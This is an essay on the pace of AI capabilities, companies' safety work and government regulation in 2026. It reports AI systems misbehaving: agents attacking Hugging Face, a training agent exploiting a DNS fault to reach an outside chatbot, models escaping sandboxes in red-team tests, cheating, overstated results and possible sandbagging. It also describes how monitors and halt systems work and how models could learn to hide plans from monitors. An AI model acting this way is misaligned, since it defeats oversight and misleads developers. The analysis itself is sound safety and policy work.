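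Going from 30-second tasks to 12-hour tasks takes about ten and a half doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Task length has doubled much faster than the number of transistors on a chip, the usual standard for fast technical progress, which long doubled about every two years. But the comparison is loose, because doubling the length of the tasks a model can do may not make it twice as good in any other sense.

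The index rises by a steady number of points while the time horizon keeps doubling. Both can describe the same progress, because METR's method treats each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. The index gains 14 points a year and the horizon doubles about three times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly five index points.

### When the tasks run out

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. It has 228 tasks, but only 31 are expected to take a person eight hours or more. It has timed people on just 5 of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. Once a model passes nearly every task, few are left for finding its limit. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" is little more than a lower bound.

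In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from 5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain, though, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

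METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

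Another problem is that the 89-day figure probably exaggerates the acceleration since 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range around 2024, but it can't explain their later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

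*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one index point, or one doubling, is always the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depend partly on the choice of scale. The objection has less force against plainer claims. Models went from completing four-minute programming tasks in 2023 to completing some day-long ones by 2026, which is fast progress on any scale.

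METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

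### Task length in real workplaces

Each of METR's tasks comes with full instructions, and a computer can check the result. Real assignments often depend on knowledge an employee has picked up over months. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is badly misleading. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of agents to estimate the longest tasks that agents could complete 80 percent of the time. The results were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models of early September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

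The gap is real, but those ratios probably overstate it. Naam converted index scores to get the 26.7 hours, which METR did not measure, and comparing the same models on both sides lowers the ratios to 33 and 41. The 80 percent standard is also harder to meet on messy work. If more than a fifth of the assignments are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80 percent overall.

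A less demanding standard gives a much longer time horizon. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Their 50 percent horizon in real work, the task length at which they succeed half the time, may therefore be around two hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

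### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI does more of the work of improving AI, past trends could underestimate future progress. In June, The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and in October Anthropic's securities filing put Claude's share of the company's code at over 90 percent for September. The filing also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

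The amount of code written is an imperfect measure of progress. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double their output, because the rest of their work would take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also have little value.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measure sorts research tasks by how far AI has automated them. Epoch AI had earlier made a similar list of more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5.

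Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 percent, and models can rate their own work inaccurately. Bias alone is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, unless newer models also overrate their work more than older ones did. Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people must check what it does.

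In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Later that year, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

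This is the best evidence for Amodei's claim, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to sustain. Another LessWrong contributor, dprkay, redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a milder acceleration, with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well.

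Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's estimate is compatible with this because its factor of two covers every cause of faster progress, not only AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI.

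Lifland and colleagues run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so their forecast depends a good deal on evidence they haven't seen.

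### From a speed-up to a runaway process

AI can speed up research without setting off runaway self-improvement. Suppose better AI adds 10 points of progress, which lead to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and the total approaches 20 points. If each round instead added more than the last in the same amount of time, progress would keep accelerating.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson thinks the METR report greatly strengthens the evidence for the first link but adds much less about the second, because AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power has not stopped the process yet, but a shortage could still stop it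 later. So Davidson expects fully automated AI research sooner than before, but thinks an explosion of progress afterwards is far from inevitable.

Reports from other companies are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of how much code and how many experiments its staff produced. FutureSearch reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

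### What AI still does badly in research

Tests of original research give the strongest reason to doubt that AI could run the whole AI research loop. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show how inventive they are.

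Kirgis and colleagues used a different test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily verified results. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since July.

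The newest models also fell short in a broader test, in which Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about the model ratings behind Anthropic's 26 percent.

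These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. Claude could double the pace of research by writing the code and running the experiments while people at Anthropic still choose the ideas, even if no model can replace a good researcher. The key question is how long the weakness in judgment will last. The Next Web reports that in an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than finding a new method, but the result suggests that judgment is improving too.

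### Capability and use

The index and the time horizon measure what models can do, not how widely people use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to spread much more slowly than capabilities grow. In its January 2026 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic also found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer.

Even so, spending is growing quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Revenue can grow this fast without AI spreading evenly, because existing customers may buy more. Customers also don't always want the strongest model. Willison summarised a Financial Times report in August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools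 thrived.

Slow adoption of AI offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker needs access to only one capable model. It also would not prevent a loss of control inside a developer that uses its newest system heavily before releasing it.

### What the trends imply about danger

Nobody knows what index score or time horizon would show that a model could take over, so extending the trend can help predict when models will gain certain abilities but not when a catastrophe would happen. The time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and would have to double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, a working month for a person. That would happen in early 2028 at the doubling time since 2019, in mid-2027 at the one since 2023, and in early 2027 at the one since 2024. A model that could complete month-long programming tasks half the time might still be unable to run a laboratory or deceive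 a government, and it might have no tendency to harm anyone.

These measures could also miss a danger. A general score can rise slowly while one hazardous skill, such as hacking, improves sharply. METR's time horizon measures what an agent can do alone, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face together did things that METR thought a single agent probably could not do. Public rankings also leave out the stronger models that companies have not yet released.

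The pace matters even without a known threshold, because it determines how much AI advances while people study it. During a six-month safety study, the index would rise about 7 points at the old rate, or about 14 if the whole frontier were advancing as fast as METR thinks Anthropic is.

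## How fast safety work inside the companies is growing

Nobody has built an equivalent of the Epoch index for safety work. Staff, money and computing power are the easiest things to count, but a company can double its safety staff without making its models any safer. Tests and published policies at least show what the staff are doing. But safety work keeps pace only if the danger from each new generation of models stays level or falls. That could take a small fraction of what companies spend on capabilities if the problems are cheap to solve, but even a much larger fraction might not be enough if they are expensive.

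### Staff, money and computing power

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, roughly 600 of them on technical research. His estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year from a very small base. Anthropic alone had about five times as many employees by July 2026 as McAleese counted in the whole field. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, though the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled in that time. Both counts predate the events of 2026, which have probably drawn more people into the field, and the count of papers leaves out research that companies don't publish.

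Spending is even more lopsided. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, which includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. If each of the 1,100 safety workers cost $1 million a year, an invented and probably generous figure, the whole field would take about 450 years to spend that much. The comparison is partly unfair because the computing power also serves customers and can run safety experiments. The share that goes to safety depends on the company, and the best-known promise about that share went badly.

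In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported, citing unnamed insiders, that the team never received the promised share. The promise also covered only a fixed amount of computing power. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

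The same percentage reappeared in August 2026, when OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", but it is a fifth of the computing power used for the monitored work only. The commitment may still prove more durable than the 2023 promise, because the computing power used for monitoring rises automatically with the amount of work that needs it.

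### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets a danger threshold, a test for whether a model has crossed it, and a safeguard that the company must have in place once it has. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically also commit to halting development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities.

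OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company may not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model has a Critical capability, the company must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cyberattacks, one sign of a Critical capability is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

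Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI expected its next models to reach a High level of cybersecurity risk. Eight months later, OpenAI tested its Astra model and could not rule out a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

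OpenAI slowed the work down because it "could not rule out" that the model was dangerous. If a company had to prove danger before acting, a test too poor to detect the danger would give the company no reason to slow down.

The framework did much less about the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework helps only if someone notices that a model is near a threshold. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

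### Commitments that changed

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version no longer commits the company to slow or stop on its own when it can't give adequate assurance about the risk. Calvin's list includes that change and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also points to costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, such as very strict filters on biology and the delayed release of Mythos. He wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

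Companies have good reasons to revise these documents. The 2023 versions were based on guesses about systems that did not yet exist, and a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But under the old policy, outsiders could see in advance what would make Anthropic stop, while Amodei's assurance depends on what he comes to believe.

OpenAI has loosened its commitments less but made them more complicated. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. On 18 August, while announcing the first of two pauses, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first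 in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that many of the framework's concerns were theoretical then. OpenAI had followed the old version when it slowed Astra, which is the best evidence so far that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control the most dangerous future systems. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it grades strictly. The grades predate the summer's incidents and the reforms that followed.

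### Anthropic's risk reports

Staff numbers and frameworks don't measure whether models are getting safer. The closest thing to a measured result is the risk report, in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from misaligned actions by the models Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025.

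Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. The second increase shows why these ratings are hard to read as a trend, since the company had only just found a danger that already existed.

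Anthropic thinks that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If that last claim is wrong, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on its ability to detect misalignment, and one limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

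METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

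This reassurance is worrying because it may not extend to more capable models. If alignment training were the main reason for the low risk, the next generation might be just as safe. But if the risk is low mainly because current models aren't able to take over, whatever their aims, each advance in capability reduces the safety margin. METR itself estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before.

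METR has also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about AI automating research.

| Anthropic's report | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, original version | Automated research | Very low | Agreed, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but Anthropic's early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

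METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The last row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An early warning threshold is supposed to show when a company will soon need stronger safeguards, so it is much less useful if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report called it plausible that AI was already more than doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, which the public version had denied.

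The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few people, Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and its staff have close social ties to AI companies, as METR discloses. Such ties would probably make a reviewer lenient, so they give more reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was low than to doubt its criticism of the evidence.

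Anthropic publishes a good deal that reflects badly on it. The lapses in its August report that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that included misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also let its grading put pressure on models' written reasoning. This could be the most damaging of the three, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

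### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the attack on Hugging Face and the early test results for Astra. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

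The new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, staff are expected to pause the work.

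Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. Axios reports the company's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The claim was surprising because Anthropic had disclosed less than three weeks earlier that Claude had broken into three real organisations. METR's later doubts about the company's monitoring make the claim look even weaker.

A real incident soon tested OpenAI's new system. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that on 20 September, an agent in training found a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses while working on a task that involved searching for information. It used the fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.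 OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

Detection was much faster than in July, when the decisive alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Stopping the agent had improved less. It took two and a half hours, which is a long time for an agent that can send thousands of messages. If the alert had the highest priority, that was also well over the 30 minutes OpenAI's own procedure allowed.

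### Safety cases, reviews and a halt system

OpenAI's reforms since then have dealt with both problems. In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing an off switch into their program. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. OpenAI is trying to remove the remaining delay.

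On paper, the larger change is in what has to happen before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become "safety cases", comprehensive arguments from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that each new level of AI capability makes such rigour difficult. Developers have nothing like the long record of metal failures that aircraft engineers can draw on, because the model they are assessing does not exist yet.

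OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do. When staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely much more on the model behaving well.

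OpenAI has already had to repair the containment around its models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack that containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks meant to be isolated. Finding these holes in a test is much better than in an attack, but a future model may find one that today's models missed.

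### What stopping cost

OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also says its pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI has not published a figure for this effect, but the Epoch index allows a rough estimate. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At 14 points a year, the frontier would move about one point in that time, or two at double the speed. In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was still roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 for first place.

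The safety measures may have slowed the company more than estimated, since the largest training run remained on hold after the first pause and monitoring uses computing power every day. They may also have slowed it less, because other research continued while the affected work stopped. Either way, the company stopped some of its most important work twice in two months and remained a leader in AI.

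That is encouraging for short stops, but not for long ones. A company that stopped alone for six months would fall 7 to 14 points behind, more than Fable 5.2's lead over every earlier model. OpenAI also knew what it wanted to fix during its pauses, and most of the work was ordinary security engineering. A company that stopped until it knew how to align a superintelligence wouldn't know how long that would take.

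### Letting AI do the safety research

If AI can speed up capabilities research, perhaps it can also speed up safety research. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do this by building an automated researcher about as good as a human and having it work on alignment. OpenAI now expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with capabilities. The attacks on OpenAI's own containment are an early example of this security work.

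Results on alignment itself are promising but uneven. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude fixed all ten but tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. If each attempt carried the same independent risk, there would be about a 91 percent chance that Claude would try to cheat at least once in a project with 100 attempts. People can tolerate that if they catch the cheating, but it would be far more serious in work that nobody knows how to check.

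Safety researchers can rely on an AI model's help only if the model is itself trustworthy. A misaligned model might do slightly worse safety research than it could on each of thousands of tasks, so that no single piece of work looked suspicious. Anthropic's August report calls this "diffuse sandbagging", treats it as a separate threat, and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A model can also cause trouble without bad intentions. Epoch found that models prefer their own work, which is a bad trait in a researcher whose conclusions will shape its successors.

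Leike's answer, given before OpenAI set up the team, was that alignment research is easier to check than to do. This argument holds better for a security hole, which anyone can confirm exists, than for a claim that a training method will keep a much more capable model honest. Researchers at Redwood Research have suggested using a weaker but better-understood model to monitor the stronger one and pass suspicious work to people. This avoids trusting the stronger model, but the check becomes less reliable as the gap between the two models grows.

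Safety research may also gain less from AI than capability research does. Current models do best at tasks that are easy to check, such as raising a model's score on a programming test or closing a security hole. Whether a well-behaved model would stay well behaved with more power is much harder to check. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is for capabilities, and nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment research.

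## How fast governments have responded

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a month to pause part of its training and extend its monitoring. Governments move much more slowly. The European Union's AI Act was proposed more than four years before its first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect, and the United States still has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

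### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the pacing problem as technology moving faster than "the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that the gap was widening because technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

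A faster government would still have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why this is difficult in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people could control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because businesses and customers depend on the technology by then. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later, and not relying on any single option.

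Governments have often escaped the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares past cases by how much people knew about a risk and how much power they had to control it. Regulators eventually made manufacturers clean up their cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Nobody could fully calculate the risks of nuclear reactors or airliners, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed on the need for strict controls. In the 1970s, scientists held off on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed whether the results could spread catastrophically.

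The article lists AI among the hard cases. The term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at all of them will probably restrict some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones. Frontier training is easier to define. A few companies do it in very large data centres, so in this respect it resembles nuclear power more than ordinary software, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights. But private investors pay for most of it, so a government can't stop it by withholding research grants.

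Responding late worked for cars because the damage built up gradually and people could repair much of it. According to the article, this pattern counts as a success only if the early harm doesn't cause a sudden collapse or become irreversible. The company leaders are warning about this kind of collapse or irreversible harm.

### Why lawmaking is slow

In the United States, a bill normally needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. An agency may then have to write detailed rules. It usually publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them, and companies can challenge the final version in court. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes chapters on how these steps cause delay and how agencies might shorten them.

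Much of the delay is deliberate. Public comment periods let outsiders point out mistakes, and courts can stop officials from exceeding their authority. A gap between passing a law and enforcing it gives companies time to comply and regulators time to hire experts. Other delays protect nobody, as when a bill waits for months because legislators are busy with something else or an industry has persuaded one committee to hold it back.

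The faster procedures each have a drawback. An American agency can issue a "direct final" rule without the usual comment period, but it must withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so the method doesn't work for controversial rules. A sunset clause makes a law expire after a set time so that legislators will review it, but they often renew such laws without much thought. Rules that state broad principles can outlast a particular technology, but companies may not know how to comply with them.

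Even detailed rules can fail to allow for expected changes. The book describes an American air pollution law that required the regulator to update the ozone standard periodically, but set deadlines only for meeting the standard in force at the time.

### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use: it banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required that users be told when they were talking to a chatbot. Sorting by use made sense for software with one purpose, but it was a poor fit for a model that could screen applicants, write computer code and answer questions about viruses.

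European governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They added rules for general-purpose models and agreed on the main points in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, so it is the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended.

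The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans began to apply in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

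The EU's AI Act might have been worse if it had passed sooner. If Parliament and the governments had passed the 2021 text within a year, it would have contained almost nothing about the models that now worry people most. The delay gave lawmakers time to notice the gap and fill it, though they were lucky that nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

### California and New York

American states have moved faster. In February 2024 a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have allowed lawsuits against them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false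 sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of an incident shows how hard it is to anticipate incidents when writing such a law. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face, less than ten months after Newsom signed the law, hurt nobody. A similar attack might therefore count only under a different clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

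New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, but its requirements don't take effect until January 2027.

Each delay in the table runs from the first proposal to the start of the main duties for frontier developers. For California, the first proposal is the bill that Newsom vetoed. The fourth column shows the delay divided by 196 days, the longest of METR's doubling times for the length of task that AI can complete.

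| Law | Proposal and start of duties | Delay | Doublings of task length | Major OpenAI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 8 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1, o3 |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | February 2024 to January 2026 | 1 year 11 months | 3.5 | o1, o3, GPT-5 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | 3.4 | o3, GPT-5, GPT-6 |

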